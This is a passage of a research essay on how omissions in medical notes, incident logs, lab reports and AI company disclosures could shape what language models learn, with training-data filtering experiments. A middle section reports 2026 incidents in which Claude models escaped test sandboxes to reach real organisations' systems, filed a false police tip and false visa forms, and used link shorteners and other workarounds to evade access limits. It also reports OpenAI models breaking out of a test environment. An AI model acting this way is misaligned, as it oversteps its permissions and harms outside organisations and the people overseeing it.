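Deliberate omissions are easier to detect when there is a change in who can read the record. Since April 2021, US federal rules have given nearly all patients quick online access to their records, including clinicians' notes, as *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* explains. Several other countries have made similar changes.

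Meier-Diedrich, Lyckblad and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation*, reviewed 42 studies of how notes changed after patients could read them online. Depending on the study, between 15% and 52% of clinicians said they had become less candid. In one of the larger surveys, described in *Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Records and Information Practices in Mental Health Care Contexts*, 147 of 667 mental health staff in Sweden (22%) said so. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* cites a much higher figure for oncologists, 67%, but from a sample of only 43.

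Clinicians mostly leave out things that are tentative or sensitive. In the studies that Meier-Diedrich and colleagues reviewed, clinicians described leaving out early suspicions of serious illness and "gut feelings" that might have helped the next doctor. They wrote about domestic violence in vaguer terms or not at all. Some kept private "shadow records" separate from the official file. An English general practitioner quoted in *Patient Online Record Access in English Primary Care* reported writing "only facts and observations" and limiting or avoiding their own thoughts. Staff in Swedish children's cancer care sometimes passed information on outside the record, according to *Pediatric oncology healthcare professionals’ attitudes to and awareness of regulations*.

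Leaving out suspicions could mislead a model about how doctors reason. Suppose doctors suspect cancer in 100 patients, and 10 of them have it. If the doctors record a suspicion only after a test confirms it, the notes contain ten suspicions, all of them correct. A model trained on these notes would treat a doctor's suspicion of cancer as almost certainly correct, when only one in ten was.

Most of the evidence for this kind of self-censorship comes from clinicians' own accounts. Only 8 of the 42 studies analysed actual notes, and their results conflict. Notes grew longer in two of them but eventually grew shorter in another. In one study, the words "distress" and "concerning for" became rarer and "improving" became more common. Doctors may have been leaving out their worries or only choosing gentler words.

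Clinicians also seem to overestimate how much they will hold back. In two of the studies, significantly more clinicians expected to become less honest in their notes once patients could read them than actually did. *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* adds that a large majority of clinicians who have used open notes want to keep them, and that few report "dumbing down" what they write.

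*Changes in Documentation After Implementing Open Notes in Mental Health Care* (Meier-Diedrich, Blease and colleagues, 2025) is the best comparison of actual psychiatric notes. The researchers collected 876 notes on 97 patients at three German clinics, from before and after patients could read them. On a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (present), the average rating for demeaning language fell from 1.60 to 1.21. Most of the ten clinicians they interviewed thought they were recording the same information as before, but three said they deliberately left things out.

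The study's design could have exaggerated or understated the effect on the record. Clinicians wrote their usual notes in the clinic's internal system, then copied or adapted them for a patient portal. The "after" notes came from the portal, so a worry missing from them could still be in the internal file. The study also excluded suicidal and psychotic patients, about whom clinicians may have had the most to hold back.

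Comparing notes from before and after also can't reveal a suspicion that a doctor never wrote down in either period. Patients can supply some of what is missing. In the Swedish survey *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, 35% of 3,131 people who had received mental health care (1,089) reported an omission in their record, and 51% reported an error. But patients can only notice omissions of things they know about, and they usually don't know the doctor's private judgment.

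### Facts that carry a legal risk

Doctors who soften a note for a patient are usually trying to avoid upsetting someone. Recording immigration status carries more serious risks, and organisations openly advise doctors to keep it out of the chart.

In *Moral Injury Among Physicians Caring for Immigrant Patients Amid Anti-Immigrant Policies* (July 2026), American physicians recommended that colleagues leave immigration status out of the electronic record and switch off AI transcription while taking sensitive histories. KFF Health News reported that California's attorney general had advised health providers in December 2024 to avoid including status in bills and medical records. California has since extended its legal protection of medical information to immigration status, according to Axios' *Immigration crackdown sets off alarms in hospitals* (2025). The advocacy group Physicians for Human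 Rights advises clinicians to ask about status only if they have to, and to store any answer separately from the medical record.

Neither this advice nor a low recording rate shows how many doctors deliberately leave immigration status out of the chart. *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status* cites a British database in which only 1.6% of nearly 600,000 patients had a code for immigrant status. Many of the others were presumably not immigrants, and busy staff may never have collected the information. In *A service evaluation of clinicians’ Signposting of asylum seekers and refugees*, 46 of 50 clinicians at an English emergency department said they never or rarely asked. Their charts would look the same as those of doctors who asked but chose not to record the answer.

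ACEP's *Navigating Immigration Enforcement in the ED* (2025) explains that Texas and Florida require hospitals to ask patients about their immigration status so that the hospitals can report the total amount of unpaid care they give to undocumented patients. These totals could serve as a rough check on charts that omit status, although patients may decline to answer.

*An Alabama-tailored human trafficking response protocol*, published in August 2026, advises clinicians to document victims' injuries and signs of coercion carefully, since the notes may matter in later court proceedings. But it also tells them to consider whether a trafficker could get access to the record, and to limit the detail accordingly. As a result, charts could be least informative for the patients in the most danger.

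Where abortion is illegal, doctors have a motive to keep it out of charts, but evidence of how often they do so is hard to find. There is better evidence about orders not to resuscitate dying patients in New York in the early 1980s. Doctors there did not know whether these orders were lawful, and many feared a lawsuit or prosecution if they put one in writing.

*Do Not Resuscitate Orders* (Golden, 1988) describes the findings of a Queens grand jury, whose report is dated February 1984. Doctors at La Guardia Hospital had staff mark do-not-resuscitate orders by attaching small purple dots to the charts of terminally ill patients. At Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center, doctors wrote the orders on a blackboard and erased them after staff had carried them out. Hospitals also used "slow codes", in which staff responded too slowly for resuscitation to succeed, while the hospital could still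 tell the family that it had done everything. *The Repeal of New York's Do Not Resuscitate Law* (Empire State Bioethics) adds that doctors at some hospitals gave the orders without the knowledge or consent of patients or their families.

Anyone who later counted written orders in those charts would have found too few. Slow codes may have distorted the record further, because if staff charted them as genuine attempts, resuscitation would seem to fail more often than it does when people really try.

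In 1987, New York passed a law that required doctors to record the patient's decision in the chart. It also made properly issued do-not-resuscitate orders lawful and gave hospital staff immunity. Many of the French pilots wanted a similar guarantee.

### Harm that hospitals do not log

Hospitals keep separate systems for recording injuries and mistakes, and US government inspectors have measured how much these systems miss. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a 2025 report from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, began with cases of harm that an earlier chart review had found among Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. The inspector general then asked the hospitals whether these events appeared in their incident reporting or other surveillance systems.

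Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports answers from 154 hospitals about 266 events. Of these events, 49% were missing from the hospitals' systems, and the inspector general could not tell whether another 16% had been recorded. Staff did not consider the event harm in 46% of the missed cases, and in 18% the hospital did not normally record events of that kind.

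The inspector general traces many of these omissions to narrow definitions of harm. A hospital might adopt a narrow definition innocently or because it wants to report less, and it's impossible to tell which from these figures. Staff who apply the definition don't have to conceal anything themselves.

Much less information reaches anyone outside the hospital. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined the 94 events that hospitals had definitely recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported only 5. Regulators therefore learned of fewer than 2% of the 266 events through mandatory reporting, partly because the rules cover so few events.

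Recording inside hospitals seems to have improved. HHS OIG found in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events. In the newer survey, the share would be 65% even if every unclear case had been missed.

Both figures probably understate the problem, because the reviewers looked for harm in patients' charts and could only find events that had left some sign there. If a surgeon kept a mistake out of both the chart and the incident system, the inspector general would not have counted it.

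### What reaches a model

These gaps can affect a model only if it learns from the records or from something based on them. Medical notes are confidential, so general-purpose models are trained on few of them and learn medicine mostly from textbooks, journal articles and web pages. Some developers train models on hospital notes, and those models learn directly from text with the omissions and false entries described above.

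A general model may sometimes have an advantage over one trained only on notes, because its training data probably includes the public web pages that advise keeping immigration status out of charts. The notes alone would include many files that don't mention status, with nothing to explain why.

Gaps in hospital records can also affect general models indirectly, when researchers publish statistics drawn from those records. For example, a paper that counted only the incidents in hospitals' own systems would miss about half of the harm that a chart review would find. A model might learn to distrust such counts because the inspector general's report is also public, but researchers would need to test whether it applies that knowledge when someone asks how safe a hospital is.

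The closest research on general models is *Cross-Care* (2024), by Shan Chen, Jack Gallifant and colleagues, which counted how often disease names appeared near words for racial and gender groups in The Pile, a large public pretraining corpus. It compared these counts with the links models made between diseases and groups, and with how common the diseases actually are in each group in the United States. The models' links differed substantially from actual prevalence. Post-training did little to resolve inconsistencies between models' answers in different languages.

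*Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) similarly compared online text, GPT-4's output and real prevalence in the United States. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so a study of a commercial model has to use public text as a stand-in. A match between that text and the model's output suggests where the output came from but can't prove it.

*First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (2026) had models repeatedly write fictional patient cases for ten diseases, then compared the patients' races with the real distribution of each disease by race. This is a good way to measure what a model has learned about who gets a disease, because each case has to describe a particular patient. But the comparison doesn't involve the training text, so it can't show why a model's cases differ from the real distribution.

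*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) compares models trained on different text. Those trained on a health-care corpus of 89 billion tokens overprescribed opioids to some ethnic groups, including American Indian patients, and underprescribed them to elderly patients. Models trained on general web text showed different patterns. The training text therefore seems to affect a model's medical judgments, although the patterns also varied with the model's design, often unpredictably.

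None of these four studies separates the effect of deliberate silence from other causes. Text can link a disease too strongly to one group simply because journalists and researchers write about that group more often, which is ordinary reporting bias. Prevalence figures are also unreliable for conditions that people hide. If the official figures come from diagnoses, a pilot who conceals anxiety from the doctor is missing from both the figures and the text, so a model could match the figures and still be wrong.

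Researchers have shown that doctors' notes and hospitals' incident systems have large gaps, and that some clinicians create such gaps on purpose. They do not appear to have traced any of these gaps to what a language model has learned. They could test for a link by training one model on doctors' notes and another on transcripts of the same visits, then asking both how often patients mention, for example, running out of food. If the second model's answer was closer to the truth, omissions from the notes would be the likely reason. The experiment would need far more than the 105 visits that Saul Weiner and colleagues studied, but AI scribes, which listen to visits and draft the notes, could in principle supply the transcripts. The transcripts would still lack any suspicion that the doctor never spoke aloud.

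## Confidential incidents and unpublished laboratory failures

Outside medicine, researchers can rarely compare a record with what happened, because the organisation that had the accident usually holds the only full account. The public learns what that organisation releases, by choice or because a law requires it.

### What keeps incidents out of public text

Secrecy clauses in settlements are fairly easy to count because they are in writing. In a 2015 study, William Sage, Joseph Jablonski and Eric Thomas examined 124 malpractice settlements by the University of Texas System and found that 110 (89%) included a secrecy clause. All 110 clauses covered the terms of the settlement, 51 also covered the facts of the claim, and 29 prohibited reports to regulators. These settlements came from one public university system that let researchers read them, and organisations that wouldn't allow this may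 use stricter clauses.

Legal privilege lets a client keep communications with a lawyer out of court. Google's lawyers at first withheld tens of thousands of records in the antitrust case, but that number counts documents, so it doesn't show how many incidents privilege hides. Privilege covers only the communication, so a witness may still have to describe the accident itself in court, although a settlement can prevent that.

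Governments can classify accidents as secret, and outsiders can't count how many they have classified. Only some cases, such as the anthrax leak described below, have become public. Companies also withhold information that could help their competitors. How much they withhold is usually unknown too, but an outside evaluator recently described one set of such redactions at an AI company in some detail.

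Fear of liability can stop people from writing anything down, as with the New York doctors who marked charts with purple dots. No study appears to have measured how many incidents go unwritten for this reason alone. Such a study would have to separate fear from haste and forgetfulness, which also cause incidents to go unreported.

### Accidents in biological laboratories

The best measurement of what share of laboratory infections are published is 75 years old. In a survey of about 5,000 American laboratories, published in 1951, Edward Sulkin and Robert Pike found 1,342 infections among workers, only about a third of which had appeared in the scientific literature. The true share was probably lower, since laboratories could ignore the survey or leave infections out of their answers.

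Stuart Blacksell and colleagues (2024) reviewed journal articles and news reports from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 infected people, eight of whom died, and 16 escapes of a pathogen from a laboratory. They warn that relying on public information biased their results, and they call for a formal worldwide reporting system. It is impossible to tell from the published reports what share of infections became public. Their count would imply about 930 infections if a third did, or about 3,090 if only a tenth did.

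The published cases may also misrepresent which laboratories are dangerous. Half of the 309 people had caught the same bacterium, *Salmonella* Typhimurium. American health officials had investigated several outbreaks of it linked to teaching laboratories, which have many students to interview and little need for secrecy. Accidents at military or commercial laboratories are probably less likely to be reported in a journal.

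Compulsory reporting reveals a different mix of events. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must report any theft, loss or release to the government. A review by government scientists counted 727 such reports from 2004 to 2010, but only 11 infections. Most of these events made nobody ill, so they left no patient for a journal to describe.

In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the security service confiscated hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992. In 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They relied partly on evidence that the authorities hadn't removed, such as gravestones and weather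 records. A language model trained only on Soviet publications from the 1980s would have learned the false claim that contaminated meat caused the outbreak.

### Anthropic's incidents in 2026

AI companies keep logs, called transcripts, of what their models do during tests. A transcript can therefore record an incident in full before anyone reads it and learns what happened.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched its own transcripts. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), states that Claude had gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. Claude had been told to break into a fictional target and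 told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything, so their own incident records could not have been used to check Anthropic's.

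The first search also missed an incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that staff found it in August in another set of transcripts, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

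A reader could easily have taken that to mean there was nothing else to find. But on 9 October the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described lesser incidents of four kinds:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee.
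- It used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

One of the forms was a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them 81 days later, on 7 October according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators.

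Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew. According to a White House statement printed in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), the company discovered these incidents in late September. The tip therefore went unnoticed for about ten weeks, and the police heard about it a week or two later.

| Incident | Happened | Anthropic found it | Public |
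|---|---|---|---|
| Access to an outside system by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Access to three other organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| False visa applications | May and August | Late September | 9 October |
| False police tip | 18 July | Late September | 9 October |

These delays were mostly not deliberate, since Anthropic could not conceal incidents it had not yet found. It did deliberately leave out detail. The October report does not name the organisations involved, both at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and Anthropic says it gives less information about each case for the same reason. The public knows about the visa applications because a State Department official told Curi and colleagues that Claude had submitted 20 of them, none of which the department processed. The Philadelphia police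 also issued their own statement, but an organisation that preferred to stay quiet would still be anonymous.

The timing of the disclosures could also mislead a model. Anthropic began searching because OpenAI had published, so reports of such incidents cluster in the second half of 2026. A model that dated the problem from the first reports would place its start in July, at least six months after the earliest case in the table.

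### The redactions in METR's assessment

Anthropic has also withheld evidence that outsiders had already examined. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR examined internal data on released and unreleased models, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis.

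METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster. That is a commercial reason, though it may also be a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts, who might have read it differently from METR, can't examine it.

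Readers of the assessment can at least see that something was withheld. METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The redactions are therefore more like skipped survey questions than like the example company's unwritten incidents. A model trained on the assessment could learn that evidence is missing and why.

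*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) comes closer to showing how omission changes what readers believe. It compares two versions of an earlier document, a report on the risks of Anthropic's models that the company published in August 2026 and a private version that it gave to METR. The public version said that Anthropic's research had sped up, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

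The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but the public wording gave a definite answer to a question that the private version left open. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Until that review came out in November, a model that learned from the public report could justifiably have stated the answer with more confidence than Anthropic had.

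An earlier report of this kind also depended on unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on internal test suites, monitoring and a staff survey, and gave only summaries of the results.

### What companies must report, and to whom

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. FPF's *California's SB 53* lists the main kinds, including harm from a catastrophic risk, some cases of tampering or loss of control that cause serious harm, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or injury. According to the statute's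 text on CounselStack, the report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use of a model.

The public cannot read these reports, which are exempt from California's Public Records Act, according to the law firm Sidley's summary of the bill. Another law firm, DWT (2025), explains that officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. The state is also due to publish annual summaries from 2027, with the information anonymised and combined. Large developers must separately send the state confidential assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

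The law also leaves out many incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. A false tip that ended up in a spam folder would presumably not qualify either. Even a broader definition would not have shortened the ten weeks in which nobody noticed the tip, because the 15 days start only at discovery. In September, the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

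New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after determining that one occurred. The reports go to a new state office, which is to publish its own annual report.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Act bars officials from disclosing trade secrets and other confidential information in these reports.

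The White House made stronger demands in October 2026. Its task force on advanced AI announced that companies must report incidents immediately, and told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the affected organisations and the public. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply.

None of these rules guarantees that a report will be available as training data for a model. Regulators could learn far more about AI incidents than the training data contains.

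### How long the gaps last and how many there are

The delays in these cases are probably shorter than those of a typical hidden incident, because researchers can measure a delay only once it has ended. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in January, and half become public after three months and half after five years. In December, the 50 published cases would have an average delay of three months, but the true average for all 100 is more than two and a half years. Every AI incident in the table happened in 2026, so none could have stayed hidden as long as the leak at Sverdlovsk.

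The total number of incidents is even harder to estimate. Anthropic found six problem runs among 141,006, but that rate comes from one company's tests, and the four most serious incidents all involved the same outside partner. Applying the rate to other developers assumes they made similar mistakes. A second search of the same company's transcripts is also a weak check on the first, because both would miss any incident that left no sign either search was designed to detect.

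### Testing a model before and after a disclosure

None of these disclosures came with a test of how language models answered questions about the incidents beforehand, but the dates make such a test possible. A researcher could ask a model whose training text ends in June 2026, and a later version whose text runs to October, whether a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems during testing that spring. By June the incident had happened, but no public text described it. The researcher would have to turn off web search and would ideally use versions of the models from before post-training, since developers may train a model how to talk about the company that made it.

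A rise from 5% to 95% on that question would mostly confirm that the later model had been trained on news of the incident. It would be more useful to ask about companies that had disclosed nothing. If the earlier model put the chance that such a company had a similar incident at 5% and the later one put it at 30%, the later model may have learned that a company's silence is weak evidence of safety. If the answer stayed at 5%, the later model had probably learned one new fact and still treated other companies' silence as reassuring.

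Almost any model would seem to underestimate the chance of hidden incidents if it were tested only on incidents that were later disclosed. Suppose 10 of 100 companies had a hidden incident, and a model gives each company a 10% chance of having had one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but if all 10 incidents became public and a researcher asked only about those companies, it would appear to have given a 10% probability to events that happened every time. A fair test also needs companies where a thorough search found nothing. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts offers something like this for serious incidents at one company, provided that the scan worked.

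The two versions of the model would also differ in other ways. The later one might be more capable, and its training text would cover other events from the same months, including OpenAI's disclosure nine days before Anthropic's. Asking both versions about unrelated companies and older incidents would help show how much the answers had shifted for these reasons. A cleaner comparison would train two otherwise identical models on the same text, with Anthropic's disclosure and all coverage of it removed for one of them.

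## Experiments that remove text before training

Researchers have trained models with and without text on a certain subject, mostly to keep models from learning something dangerous. None of these experiments was designed to study concealment. But because the researchers chose what to remove, they can attribute a difference between the models to the missing text. Nobody can do that with what a doctor leaves out of medical notes or a company leaves out of its files.

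### Removing a whole subject

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about "dual-use" biology, which has both medical uses and possible uses in weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final part that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final part and cleared many of them, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, with other text replacing the removed documents.

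The team tested the models on relatively harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Multiple-choice questions on this subject are often easy to guess, and picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. So the team also used 1,076 questions without showing the model the options together, and compared the probability it gave to each answer. On these questions, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent decline.

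The filtered models could still use biology that appeared in the prompt. They did well on 1,000 questions when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Similarly, a model that has never read about a company's accident could presumably answer questions about it if a user pasted in the accident report. That doesn't help if nobody wrote a report or the user doesn't know one exists.

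O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing documents with false text. They had a language model rewrite the biology documents with errors, subtle in one version and blatant in another, and added the results to the training text. Training on the false documents didn't further reduce the filtered models' knowledge, and it often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better, and that documents falsified one at a time didn't give them a coherent false belief. Real cover stories are usually more consistent. Soviet officials, for example, kept to one explanation for the deaths at Sverdlovsk. This experiment doesn't show whether training on a story like that would mislead a model.

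Removing whole documents is also a crude method. An article about indoor farming may contain one clause about salmonella, and a document filter must either keep the clause or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared this method with removing individual tokens. They removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

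The researchers calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest model trained without medical tokens, with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in unrelated subjects barely changed.

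These models still answered medical questions. Some of their answers rambled or repeated the same word, but others were fluent and false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. So a model may not sound uncertain about a subject missing from its training text. Chat training may be partly responsible, since Rathi and Radford had trained these models to respond to users.

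A simple classifier that read the filtered models' internal activations could still separate medical text from other text almost as well as it did in unfiltered models, although it struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. The researchers then trained the models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The model without medical tokens declined new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and declined few other questions. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to distinguish subjects it had been trained on from those it had not. If so, developers could teach a model to admit ignorance of a subject that its training data omits entirely. However, a model trained without whole medical documents, rather than without individual medical tokens, declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

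### Removing single facts

Most secrets concern one person or event within a subject that people write about freely. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by removing 500 chosen facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, from Persian text only. They took a small model that had learned from English text and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of the Persian text. The experiment therefore also tested whether a model can transfer knowledge from a language in which the facts haven't been removed.

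The researchers then asked about the facts in Persian. Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were plausible. For example, the wrong answers for an Iranian's birthplace were other large Iranian cities.

| What the researchers did to the Persian text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| Left it complete | None | 46.6% |
| Removed random sentences unrelated to the facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |
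| Removed sentences that mention both the subject and the answer | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| Removed all sentences that mention the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% |
| Replaced all sentences that mention the subject with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% |
| Gave the model no Persian text | All | 26.0% |

The random removal shows that losing 8% of the text did little harm in itself. What mattered was which sentences went.

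Removing the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer lowered the model's score by only 6.6 percentage points. Oji and colleagues think the model learned many of the facts from neighbouring sentences. For example, a page might read "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He died in Princeton." Neither sentence contains both "Einstein" and "Princeton", so this filter would keep both, and a model that reads them together can still learn where Einstein died.

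The other possible explanation is that the model already knew these facts from English. To check this, the researchers looked at facts that the model got wrong in English. It still got 30.1% of them right in Persian after the sentence removal, but only 24.4% after every mention of the subject was removed. The model with no Persian training scored 24.1% on the facts it got wrong in English, so the strictest removal apparently eliminated what the Persian text taught about these facts.

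Very little knowledge carried over from English to Persian. Under the strictest removal, the model correctly answered in Persian 39.9% of the questions it could answer in English, and 24.4% of those it could not. This 15.5-point difference roughly measures how much knowledge carried over, though some of it may only reflect that certain questions are easier in any language. In the model without Persian training, the difference was 3.4 points.

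The knowledge that crossed over from English mostly concerned famous subjects. When a subject appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text, the model did about as well as if it had learned nothing. For subjects with between one and ten million English mentions, it correctly answered in Persian 51% of the questions that it could answer in English, compared with 82% when the Persian text was complete. People and places from the Persian-speaking world had a median of only 284 mentions in English, against 196,000 for the rest. This suggests that foreign coverage may not make up for what local sources leave out, because a local official or factory may hardly appear in other languages. However, Persian and English have different scripts, and the model had only 572 million parameters. Transfer might be better with larger models or more similar languages.

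When the researchers replaced each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that kept the name, the model surprisingly did worse than when the name was missing altogether. They suggest that repeatedly seeing a name in neutral sentences may weaken what a model learned about it in English, though the repetition itself could also have done harm. Official files often mention people in this neutral way, so the test would be worth repeating with realistic documents.

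The scores also depended on how easily a model could guess. When Oji and colleagues used randomly chosen wrong answers, the score under the strictest removal rose from 32.4% to 42.4%. A Persian name suggests an Iranian birthplace, so a model can rule out Berlin without knowing anything else about the person. Guessing from what is typical works reasonably well for birthplaces but badly for concealed illnesses or accidents, which are usually atypical.

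An experiment entirely in English had a similar result. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and intermediate versions. They found when in training a model first learned a group of facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then went back to an earlier version and repeated that stretch of training with some documents swapped for unrelated ones.

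Swapping the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer reduced learning but did not stop it. Accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers swapped every document that mentioned either one, which meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents. The researchers changed only a short stretch of training, so some of the learning that remained after the narrower swap could have come from earlier text.

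People who hide an accident withhold less text than these experiments remove. A company can keep the accident out of print, but a model will still train on many other documents about the company. Those documents help the model learn about the accident only if they contain some trace of it.

### Facts that no document states

Besides the task of identifying a hidden city, *Connecting the Dots* (2024) included one closer to estimating how often something happens. Each training document showed the result of one flip of a named coin, and none stated the coin's bias. After training, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could report whether a coin was biased, which required combining the results of more than a hundred flips.

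GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. GPT-3.5 essentially failed the city and coin tasks when it saw up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of training on them. This suggests that the trained models had combined the clues during training and weren't just recalling them when questioned. Both models are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

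Models can also learn an unstated grammatical rule. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment that removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text. The models still learned to handle such phrases because the text contained related constructions. But in another experiment with invented words, models learned from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

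Related knowledge seems to help with computer programming too. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes a seven-billion-parameter model trained on text from which researchers had filtered out the programming language Rust. Of the Rust programs this model wrote, 17.6% compiled, meaning that they were valid enough for a computer to translate, compared with 44.7% for a model whose training text included Rust. The filtered model presumably drew on what it had learned about similar languages. After both models were trained on another 500 million tokens of unfiltered text, the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%. If knowledge of hidden events works the same way, a model could catch up quickly once a subject becomes public.

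The experiment most like inferring an unspoken opinion is in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They wrote each set of reactions from the point of view of someone with a certain belief about themselves, for example that they were incapable or unlovable. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

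The researchers trained ten models on one set of reactions at a time, then gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians. The questions covered other topics, such as how the model would cope with a problem or explain a setback, and each offered six replies reflecting different beliefs. Before training, the models picked each belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they picked the trained belief's reply 14 to 24 percentage points more often. When given factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable also said "I don't know" three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief.

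Wu and colleagues checked whether a few revealing sentences caused the effect. They rated how easily a reader could infer the belief from each reaction, then trained models on only the half where it was harder to infer. The effect was somewhat smaller but spread to the rest of the questionnaire in about the same proportion. A doctor who never writes down a suspicion might similarly reveal it through the tone of many notes or the tests they order. But the experiment tested how models describe themselves, which is quite different from whether they can tell what happened to a patient.

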